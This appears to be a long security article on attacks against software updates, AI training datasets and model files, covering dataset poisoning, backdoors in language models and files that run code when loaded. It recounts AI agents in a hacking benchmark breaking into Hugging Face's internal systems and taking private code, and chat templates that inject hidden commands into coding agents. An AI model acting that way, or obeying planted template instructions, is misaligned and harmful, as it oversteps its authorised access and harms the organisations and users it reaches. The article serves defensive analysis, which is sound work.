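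ESET studied an attack that used the updater of Sogou Pinyin, a popular program for typing Chinese. The updater contacted the attackers' machine over HTTP and received instructions to download a file from what looked like Sogou's own address. When it tried to do so, it was redirected again. The file was a small malicious program that downloaded a second one, which installed the group's spying tool. Since 2019, ESET has seen victims of the group's malicious updates in the United States, Taiwan, mainland China, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Cambodia, including a university in Beijing.

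Verifying a signature on the file would very probably have stopped this, because controlling the router did not give the group the software maker's private key. ESET does not discuss signatures, so this is an inference from how the attack worked. HTTPS with proper certificate checks should also have stopped it earlier, when the updater connected to the wrong machine.

### Where the encryption ends early

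TLS protects data between the two machines that hold the session keys, and one of those machines is often a network device rather than the laboratory's computer or the site's storage server.

Many organisations use a firewall that inspects encrypted traffic for malicious files. To allow this, the organisation creates its own certification authority, gives the firewall the authority's private key, and sets every office computer to trust the authority. When a researcher connects to the hosting site, the firewall makes a certificate in the site's name and completes one handshake with the researcher's computer and another with the real site. The firewall holds the dataset in its memory as plaintext between the two connections.

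If the hostile device in the laboratory's case is such a firewall instead of a simple router, the attacker can read the emails and change their labels while the researcher's computer still reports a valid connection. He may also be able to copy the authority's private key. With that key, he can impersonate almost any website to the laboratory's computers from any point on their network path. He can do this even after the laboratory replaces the firewall, until someone removes the old authority from every machine.

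A hosting site's load balancer, which spreads visitors across many servers, commonly ends the TLS connection and holds the private key for the site's certificate, so a compromised one exposes every customer's downloads. A VPN gateway removes the VPN's encryption and has access to the traffic inside, but an https connection running through the VPN is still protected by its own encryption.

Someone may also have turned certificate checking off. Download tools and programming libraries usually have a setting for this, and an engineer may use it to get past an error message. An inspecting firewall can cause such an error if a program is not set up to trust the organisation's private certificate authority. Without this check, the connection is still encrypted, but the program does not verify who holds the other key. The attacker can then run the two separate key agreements described above without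 causing an error on either computer.

### Genuine certificates in the wrong hands

Certification authorities issue most web certificates automatically, after checking that the applicant controls the domain. An authority might ask the applicant to place a particular file on the website and then fetch that file. The site may not have a certificate yet, so the authority often checks over plain HTTP.

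The attacker on the laboratory's router can't exploit this, because the authority's request to the hosting site takes a different path, but an attacker who can divert internet routes may be able to. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and neighbouring networks often can't check these announcements. A network that falsely announces someone else's addresses can receive some or all of the traffic meant for them.

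Thieves did this on 3 February 2022 to users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They used a rogue network to announce the addresses of a developer site belonging to Kakao, a South Korean technology company, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack*. Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security* explains that the thieves then asked the certificate authority ZeroSSL for a certificate in the developer site's name, and received a genuine one because ZeroSSL's check went to their server, which gave the expected response.

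KLAYswap's pages loaded a script from the Kakao site. Internet Society's *KlaySwap* recounts that visitors received a malicious version of it for about two hours. Their browsers had no reason to warn them, since the certificate was valid. The thieves took about $2 million without having to break into KLAYswap's or Kakao's servers. A web page can list the hash of a script it expects, and a browser that supports this will refuse any other version. This check would have stopped the malicious script, because KLAYswap's own pages still came from KLAYswap.

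Certification authorities now have to check a website from several places at once, because a false route often reaches only part of the internet. A check from Frankfurt may go to the attacker while one from Singapore reaches the real site. The CA/Browser Forum (2024), in which certification authorities and browser makers set the rules for web certificates, adopted this requirement by ballot in August 2024. According to SwissSign, itself a certification authority, the rule took effect on 15 September 2025 with at least two checking locations in addition to the authority's main one.

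Since 15 March 2026, the minimum has been three locations, and those that confirm the result must lie in at least two internet registry regions (Bonjean, 2026, *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*). Under SwissSign's timetable, the minimum rises to four in June 2026 and five in December. DigiCert gives 15 December as the deadline for the increase to five and planned to use six locations from the start of that month.

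These rules make a theft like the one from KLAYswap harder, but a false route that spreads to nearly the whole internet can still misdirect the checks from every location. The rules also don't help when the applicant actually controls the domain, for example by buying an expired one that a web dataset still links to.

### When the server sends the wrong file

In each case so far, the attacker had to get between the user and the genuine server. The people who hijacked updates for Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, worked from the server's end. The Hacker News' *Notepad Hacked* (2026) quotes the developer, Don Ho, as saying that they compromised the company hosting his website, which let them intercept and redirect update traffic without needing a flaw in the editor's code. When he disclosed this in February 2026, he did not yet know exactly how they had done it.

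The attackers had access from June to 2 December 2025, according to a copy of Ho's statement kept by Aix-Marseille Université, though according to one expert's analysis, the attack itself ended on 10 November. They sent malicious updates only to some users. The security firm Kaspersky identified victims including a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT provider in Vietnam, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*. Another firm, Rapid7, attributes the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-sponsored group.

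HTTPS offers little protection against an intruder who controls the web server. The intruder can usually use the server's genuine certificate, so the user's computer will complete a valid handshake with them.

A signature check on the installer would probably have worked, as long as Ho kept the signing key away from the hosting company. But for much of the period, either the installer had no suitable signature or nothing checked it. Notepad++ (2025) acknowledged in July that version 8.8.2 had no Windows code-signing certificate, when it began signing with a certificate from its own private authority. Later releases carried a commercial certificate. The updater still did not cryptographically verify the installer or the instructions telling it what to download until version 8.8.9, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-15556*, the entry in the US government's database of security flaws.

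In that version, released on 9 December 2025, the updater checks the installer's signature and certificate and aborts if either is wrong, according to the Notepad++ (2025) release notice. Version 8.9.2 added a mandatory check on signed update instructions, which makes it harder for an intruder to steer users towards an older installer that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

The laboratory's dataset is exposed in the same way. If someone broke into the hosting site and relabelled the emails before the laboratory downloaded them, TLS would deliver the altered file without an error, because it only authenticates the server and protects data in transit. It does not authenticate the university group that made the dataset, so it would also not detect an impostor who uploaded a file under the group's name.

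## How unverified datasets are poisoned, and what a hash check catches

A signature can protect the laboratory's 100,000 emails because one publisher puts them all in one file. Many of the largest training datasets are instead collected from the open web. In *AI Data Security*, NSA and its partners sort these into curated lists of links, snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia that anyone can edit, and open crawls, which collect whatever pages a program finds. An attacker can get material into any of them without breaking into a computer.

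### Buying a piece of a dataset

LAION-5B is a list of five billion image addresses, each with a caption. It doesn't include the images, which would fill several hundred terabytes and the publisher may have no right to copy. Anyone training on the list has to download the images from the websites that host them, perhaps years after the publisher compiled it. If the publisher signs the list, the signature covers only the addresses and captions, so it would still be valid if every image had changed.

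In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. They call the attack split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content at the same address.

The simplest method is to buy an expired domain. If a photographer's website hosts 5,000 of the listed images and she stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and put new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, so he must choose domains whose captions suit his purpose. He can also get a genuine certificate for the domain, as the researchers did for the ones they bought.

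To find out how many domains were for sale, they looked up every domain in ten lists in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar would sell it. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the lists, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M.

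An attacker may need to replace far fewer images. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. All of these images came from domains the researchers could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model then misclassified a chosen picture in the way they wanted 60% of the time. They also tried to make an image generator's safety filter block a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

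The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so its reach depends on how many people still download them. The researchers bought six expired domains from each list and recorded the requests that arrived. After excluding ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every request for an image with a "not found" error, so none of these downloads was poisoned.

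### What a hash in the list catches

The publisher can prevent the swap by adding a hash to each entry in the list. If xᵢ is the image at address i when the publisher lists it, the entry includes

hᵢ = H(xᵢ)

The consumer downloads an image xᵢ′, computes H(xᵢ′) and discards the image if the result is not hᵢ. This catches any image that a later buyer of the domain has swapped. A signature on the list also protects the images, because the list contains their hashes.

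Publishers have been slow to add hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten lists, six of the lists gained SHA-256 hashes of their images, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests. But three datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no cryptographic hashes. These findings date from the paper's 2024 revision, so a developer should check the current version of a list before relying on it.

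Even when a list includes hashes, download scripts may not check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of celebrity faces, both included hashes. The researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could verify them, and PubFig users had to run that check separately.

A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since it was hashed. If a publisher computes hashes at release instead of when it first collects each image, an attacker who buys a domain in between can substitute another image, and the published hash will match it. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

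Adding hashes to an old list creates the same problem. According to Carlini and colleagues, the original image files of LAION-400M were not saved, so the hashes added later were probably computed from later copies. When the researchers downloaded the images in April 2022, about five months after the version they used as the original, roughly 175 million had measurably changed. Most of those changes were presumably harmless, but if someone had poisoned an image before it was hashed, the check now accepts the poisoned version. Hashes also don't help against an attacker who owned the website from the start.

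A hash check can discard much of a dataset because it also rejects harmless changes. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M from the original 2018 download. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available.

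An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 images in that list. Nearly all the images the check rejects are therefore harmless, even during an attack, and a developer can't tell from a failed hash which ones the attacker replaced. A developer who needs as much data as possible has a clear reason to skip the check.

COYO-700M instead uses a perceptual hash, which stays about the same when a picture is resized, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original. NSA and its partners suggest that curators periodically download their own lists again and review whatever has changed. A curator could then give harmless images new hashes and put them back into use, but for Conceptual Captions that would mean reviewing 1.8 million pictures.

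### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes of the whole encyclopedia, because it doesn't allow programs to copy its live pages in bulk. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a malicious edit first, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

The attacker needs to know when the snapshot program will reach a given article. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Since they move at about the same speed each time, the attacker can estimate

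tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, which Wikimedia publishes, and the bracket is how long the last snapshot took to reach article i. If the last one started at midnight and copied the article at 09:20, and the new one starts at 01:00, the attacker expects it at about 10:20. Wikipedia doesn't publish the copying time of each article, but the researchers inferred it from which edits had made it into the snapshot. Most of their predictions were right to within about half an hour, with roughly another half hour of uncertainty about the true time.

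They then studied 18 months of edits to see how long bad ones survived. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who edits too early risks having the change removed before the snapshot, and one who edits too late misses it. They conservatively estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median was 8.2%.

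The 6.5% figure is a calculation, since the researchers made no edits themselves. It also assumes that Wikipedia wouldn't block an account that suddenly edits a huge number of articles, though it surely would. An attacker who wants to poison only one article can read the figure as a roughly one in fifteen chance per attempt, and can try again at the next snapshot.

In May 2025, NSA and its partners repeated the main figures from this research, but without some important conditions.

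| Figure in the guidance | What Carlini and colleagues found | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| As little as $60, for example for COYO-700M | $60 a year buys control of at least 0.01% of the images | Uses domain prices from July 2023 |
| Roughly $1,000 in many cases | $1,000 buys between about 0.01% and 0.6%, depending on the list | The attacker cannot change the captions |
| As much as 6.5% of Wikipedia | About 6.5% of articles, if the attacker edits every article once | Wikipedia does not block or slow him |

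None of this makes the attacks impractical, because poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough in the image experiment. The Wikipedia figure is the most likely to mislead, since readers could take it to mean that an attacker could realistically corrupt one article in fifteen.

A hash of the finished snapshot doesn't catch a malicious edit, because the hash is computed with the edit already included. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker doesn't know when to edit them. If editors take 2.5 hours to remove a bad edit and the snapshot takes 24 hours, a single edit would then miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from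 50% to 90%. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but in May 2025 NSA and its partners still described the snapshot times as known.

### Open crawls

Common Crawl, a petabyte-sized collection of web pages, is harder to protect. A hash shows only that a downloaded file is the one Common Crawl published. A new page has no earlier version to compare it with, and comparing versions of an old page doesn't help much, since a news site's front page may legitimately change completely every day.

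An attacker can also put up a website and wait for the crawler, without buying an expired domain or timing an edit. The crawler may not come, though, and a developer may not keep his pages. NSA and its partners advise organisations that lack the resources to examine crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because they depend on the open web for much of their text.

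### How much poison a model needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, often assuming that the attacker controlled around 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This suggested that large models were fairly safe, because few attackers could plant that much.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave most of the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text,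 then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

After training, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text in their training data.

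The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests containing the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

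These results count against one of the defences in the May 2025 guidance. When there are only a few poisoned examples, NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues found that attacks worked equally well on models trained on over 20 times more clean data. Training on clean data after the poisoning did slowly weaken the German backdoor. Developers might therefore benefit from training on their most trusted data last, although the researchers tested only three backdoors this way and the weakening followed no clear pattern.

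The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. The largest model studied was far smaller than leading commercial ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

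They also put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it in from outside. At a success rate of 6.5%, he would need about 3,800 timed edits to get 250 malicious ones into a Wikipedia snapshot. Several hundred random tokens at the end of an article would be easy to notice, and an ordinary quality filter would probably remove them. Fluent German, or a fraudulent email labelled as harmless, would be much harder to find.

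### Data that carry hidden traits

The poisoned documents in those experiments contained the behaviour the attacker wanted, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

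A content filter would find nothing here, since the data are only numbers. The file's hash would also match, because nobody altered the file after the teacher model wrote it. A dataset's contents may not reveal who ran the teacher model or with what instructions, which matters because developers increasingly train on text that other models have written.

It is unclear how widely this applies. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in another, Gemma-3-4B-it. The 2026 reply attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights face less risk. But OpenAI doesn't disclose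 how its fine-tuning service works, so the reply concentrates on open models, and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are harder to explain with confidence.

### How well the other defences work

Hashes can't detect material that was bad from the start, so developers also need ways to examine the content. For example, an attacker might add 250 fraudulent emails to the university group's dataset, each mentioning a "parcel review" and labelled harmless, so that the company's model will let through any later fraud that uses the phrase.

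*Filtering and anomaly detection.* NSA and its partners recommend removing statistically unusual data before every training run. This works well against crude poison such as random tokens. The 250 emails are harder to detect because each is ordinary in length and vocabulary. A better check would compare each label with the prediction of a separate model trained on trusted emails, which might classify most of the 250 as fraud. But this requires trusted data, and if the company had enough of it, it wouldn't need the university's dataset.

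Attackers can also design poison to get past filters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, cites a paper titled *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*. Souly and colleagues describe how Bouaziz and others (2025) taught a model a secret response to certain prompts that never appeared in the training data, so a filter that searched for those prompts would find nothing.

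Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then study both the dataset and the model. A company that keeps its training data can search it again when better tools appear, and retrain the model if it finds poisoned samples.

*Agreement among sources.* For crawled data, NSA and its partners suggest using an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. But the developer loses everything that appears only once, which for text would include most articles and forum posts. Websites also copy from each other, so a false statement in one popular source can soon appear on 20 sites and look well supported.

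*Quarantine.* NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system, scan them for malicious content and poisoning, and move them to internal systems only once they pass. Isolation helps against datasets that execute code when opened, but catching the 250 emails depends on the scan. A few weeks in quarantine may still help with a popular dataset, because somebody else might discover the problem in the meantime.

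*Ensembles.* A company can train several models on different parts of the data and compare their answers. If it divides the university's emails randomly among five models, each gets about 50 of the 250 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few for their gibberish attack, so 50 might be too few here, though a small email classifier could behave quite differently from a language model. The attacker can plant 1,250 emails instead, but that many would be easier to notice.

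Dividing the training data at random spreads a large attack across all five models, which may then agree on the wrong answer. If all the poison comes from one supplier, giving each model data from a different supplier works better, because only one model learns the backdoor and the other four can outvote it. The models have to vote while the system is in use, because comparing them before deployment reveals the backdoor only if a test email happens to mention a parcel review. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that ensembles may take too many resources for lower-risk systems. Few companies could train five large language models, though five email classifiers are affordable.

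### Abrupt changes and slow ones

A company that misses the poison before training might still notice its effects later. But models also normally become less accurate as the world changes, which engineers call drift. For example, a model trained on last year's emails catches fewer scams as fraudsters invent new stories. According to the NSA and its partners, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to mean that somebody is trying to compromise the model.

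An abrupt change in data is a good reason to investigate, but the cause will often be innocent. In the paper's first example of drift, a data source switches from miles to kilometres, which would turn a distance of 10 into 16.1 overnight. Software updates and company mergers can cause equally sudden changes, and most organisations probably experience many more of these than poisoning attacks.

A backdoor is more dangerous when the model otherwise performs normally. A backdoored email model would catch fraud as well as before, except when an email mentioned a parcel review. If the company receives 10,000 fraudulent emails a month and the attacker sends three with that phrase, the catch rate falls by at most 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart of monthly accuracy. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned model behaved normally when it saw phrases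 that resembled the trigger, so testing similar phrases wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

An attacker can also poison the dataset slowly. If the company retrains its model every week on emails that users have reported, he could submit ten false reports a week and have 250 in the dataset after 25 weeks. Any loss of accuracy would be gradual, and under the rule the company would attribute it to drift. NCSC-NZ and its partners add that comparing a model's results with a reference dataset works only if nobody has poisoned the reference as well.

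Monitoring can still catch an attacker who wants to make the model useless, since he has to change its ordinary behaviour. Individual mistakes are worth checking, as well as averages. Three missed frauds with the same odd phrase are a possible sign of poisoning, even if they don't affect the monthly figure.

### Whether attackers are already doing this

Everything described so far is a demonstration by researchers or a calculation. In their 2026 guide, NCSC-NZ and its partners say that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but neither of the two kinds of support they give for this claim is strong.

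The 2026 guide cites joint reporting on AI data security as having "confirmed" that malicious actors poison data. This reporting is almost certainly the May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners, some of whom also backed the 2026 guide. The 2025 guidance does say that malicious actors use data poisoning, but it names no victim, attacker or poisoned dataset. Its most specific evidence is research by Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned only their own copies of the data. The agencies may know of secret cases that readers can't check.

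NCSC-NZ and its partners also cite unnamed research from 2025. In the first edition of the guide, from October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, wrote that around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. In the March 2026 edition, NCSC-NZ and its partners made the much weaker claim that "several" had been. The original figure probably came from a survey by IO, in which 26% of 3,001 security managers in Britain and the United States, or about 780, said that their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year.

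The agencies were right to drop the number. IO is a security and compliance company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, so it benefits when firms worry about security. The bigger problem is that managers can report only what somebody noticed, and NCSC-NZ and its partners describe poisoning as hard to detect. Some respondents may also have counted ordinary bad data, or chatbot attacks unrelated to training. The survey report, ISMS.online's *State of Information Security Report 2025* (2025), places data poisoning among "emerging concerns", which is odd if a quarter of firms have already suffered it.

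Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two lists for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain with more than ten images fitted this pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

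This is better evidence than the survey, but it covers only two lists, and for LAION-400M it stops in August 2022. The search also couldn't have found an attacker who owned a website before the publisher listed it. Large-scale poisoning may well be rare so far, although a successful backdoor is the attack least likely to become public. Criminals already have the skills, since they buy expired domains to spread malware, steal users' data and take over old email addresses.

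## Datasets and model files that run code when opened

A malicious file can do damage as soon as a program opens it, whereas a poisoned email can harm the company only after somebody trains a model on it. Few people expect a table of emails or a file of model weights to run code, but several common formats allow it. Others let a file pull in material from elsewhere on the user's computer.

### How opening a file can run a program

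Python programs often save their data with pickle, a format built into the language. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and Python carries them out in order. One kind of instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild objects such as dates or arrays of numbers. But the file's author can name almost any function on the computer that loads the file, including one that runs operating-system commands. Python runs the command during loading, and the person who opened the file may still get a working model.

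Some datasets and models come with their own Python code. A dataset may need a script to unpack an unusual layout, and a model with a new design needs code that defines it. On Hugging Face, a model's configuration file can point to Python files in the same repository, the folder where the publisher keeps the model. The standard loading library runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The user is then running code written by someone they may know nothing about.

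Configuration files can also contain templates, which are text with gaps for a program to fill in. Jinja2, a common template language, allows conditions, loops and calculations in the gaps. Unless the program evaluating them restricts what they can access, an attacker can write a template that uses Python's own functions to run a command. This attack is called template injection.

A data file can do harm without running code if it refers to other files. HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets an author describe a column of data in one file and store the numbers in another. The description gives the second file's name, a starting position and a length, and the program reading the data fetches those bytes. This lets a laboratory use a huge recording without copying it. But an attacker can write a description that points to a file on the computer running the program, such as the first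 2,000 bytes of a password file. The program will load the passwords as data, and the attacker can read them if the program displays that data to him.

### What weights-only formats leave open

Safetensors is a format for model weights that avoids most of this risk. The file starts with a header that lists the shape and position of each tensor, or block of numbers. Everything after the header is numbers, so the loader has no instructions to run. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file if its tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header.

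GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, is more tolerant. If the weights begin at byte b, and tensor i starts oᵢ bytes after that and is nᵢ bytes long, the weights end at

E = b + max(oᵢ + nᵢ)

Programs that run GGUF models never read past E, the end of the tensor data. In a toy model whose tensor data starts at b = 10,000 and consists of one tensor of 500,000 two-byte numbers, E = 1,010,000. If the file is 12,480,000 bytes long, these programs never read the last 11.47 megabytes. Düzgün found spyware of that size in the same position in a real model.

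Hidden bytes, including malware in the weights themselves, do nothing until somebody extracts and runs them. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study, hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights. The safetensors format can't prevent this, because slightly altered weights are still valid numbers. An attacker who used one bit of each weight could hide 125 megabytes in a model with a billion weights.

Safetensors also doesn't secure the other files in the repository. These can include Python code and usually include a chat template, a small Jinja2 program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A malicious template can add instructions that the user never sees, even when the template engine blocks its access to the operating system. No file format reveals a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data.

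| What the user opens | Can it run code by design? | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | The code can do anything the user can |
| Repository with its own Python code | Yes, if the user allows it | The code may download more code later |
| HDF5 file | No | The reader may fetch private files from its own disk |
| GGUF file | No | Hidden bytes after the weights, malicious chat template inside |
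| Safetensors file | No | Malicious template or code in neighbouring files, data hidden in the weights |

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's own systems by using a reference to an outside file and then a template. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruders were its agents, which it was testing on a benchmark of hacking skill.

On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The next day, an agent published its own dataset in HDF5 format. Hugging Face has a service that opens uploaded datasets and returns their first rows to anyone who asks. The agent's dataset referred to files on the machine running the service, so the service returned the contents of those files. They included the service's source code and its settings, which contained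 passwords and access tokens. The service checked remote addresses that a dataset drew its contents from, but not paths on its own disk, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, initially described the HDF5 step as running code, counting it as one of two "code-execution paths" in the company's dataset processing. The company's fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrects this. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the HDF5 step as reading local files and only the template step as running code.

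Heber (2026), director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, agrees that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code and that external storage behaved as documented. He still wants HDF5 to have a mode for untrusted files that refuses such references by default. Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software, but the HDF5 library did not change, so other services that open strangers' HDF5 files may have the same weakness.

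Heber's account covers only external storage. OpenAI also describes another HDF5 technique, which made a worker return some of the memory next to the data it was reading. This technique relied on a memory error rather than a documented feature, and such errors can occur in software for reading any file format.

Next, an agent put a Jinja2 template expression into a dataset's configuration, and the service evaluated it without restrictions. The agent first confirmed, without running a command, that this method could run one. Agents then used it to run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets. They took full control of at least one underlying server, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage and internal systems, and over a weekend used them to enter several internal clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services. They had administrator powers in one cluster.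 Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, so persistence contributed a lot to the attack's success.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark. They also read some records of search queries and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

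These findings are reassuring but limited. The 17,600 actions are the ones Hugging Face could recover, partly from the agents' own logs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruders not releasing unauthorised software doesn't prove they couldn't have. To check a dataset without relying on Hugging Face's word, a user would have needed the dataset author's signature.

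As with any file from a dishonest publisher, a signature on the malicious dataset would not have protected Hugging Face.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security site malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five of them, or about one in 655,000, were malicious. These five came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

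The report's title calls those downloads "victims", although the text states that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A download is also not an infection, because loading these files does nothing harmful by itself. Düzgün promotes a free scanner that looks for the tricks the report describes, and so has a reason to make the threat sound large. I still find the basic result credible, partly because Düzgün published file fingerprints and detection rules that others can test. Five is probably too low as a count of all malicious models, since the scan covered only models still online, and a search for suspicious templates and hidden bytes can't find a backdoor in the weights.

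An account called Mir2k published two of the five, and those two had 1,946 of the downloads. Each model file had a Windows program stored after the weights, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that both models had harmless chat templates when Mir2k uploaded them. Mir2k replaced the templates on 26 November, and from then on the models began every answer with a line of commands. Pasting that line into PowerShell, a Windows command tool, would extract the hidden program and start it.

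The other three models, from the account timdedid, targeted AI coding agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake instruction to download a script and run it. This could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands, which many people do because a coding agent is of little use otherwise.

Researchers had already shown in the lab that templates could do this. Düzgün credits the firm Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden template instructions in July 2025 and Fogel and colleagues with testing them on 18 models in 2026. The new part was Mir2k's combination of a program in the model file with a template that the attacker armed later.

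### What pinning a version would have prevented

Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a repository, and a user can pin one so that exactly that version always loads, regardless of later changes. Engineers often recommend pinning to protect against malicious updates. For the Mir2k models, the result of pinning depends on when the user downloaded them and what the user did next.

| What the user did | Hidden program on disk | Template that displays the command |
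|---|---|---|
| Downloaded before 26 November and pinned that version | Yes | No |
| Downloaded before 26 November, then took the update | Yes | Yes |
| First downloaded after the update and pinned that version | Yes | Yes |

Pinning the early version would have kept the dangerous command off the user's screen, but the spying program would still have been on his disk, inactive unless something else extracted it. A hash check would have passed in all three cases, because each user received the version he asked for.

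Pinning a version works best when somebody has examined it first. Here, a reviewer who read only the chat template would have approved the early version. To reject it, he would also have had to notice that the file was longer than its weights.

### The fake Privacy Filter

Pinning is even weaker when a repository contains only a small program that downloads the rest. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News. By 7 May, an account called Open-OSS had published an imitation with nearly the same description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the main difference in the description was an instruction to run a script that came with the model.

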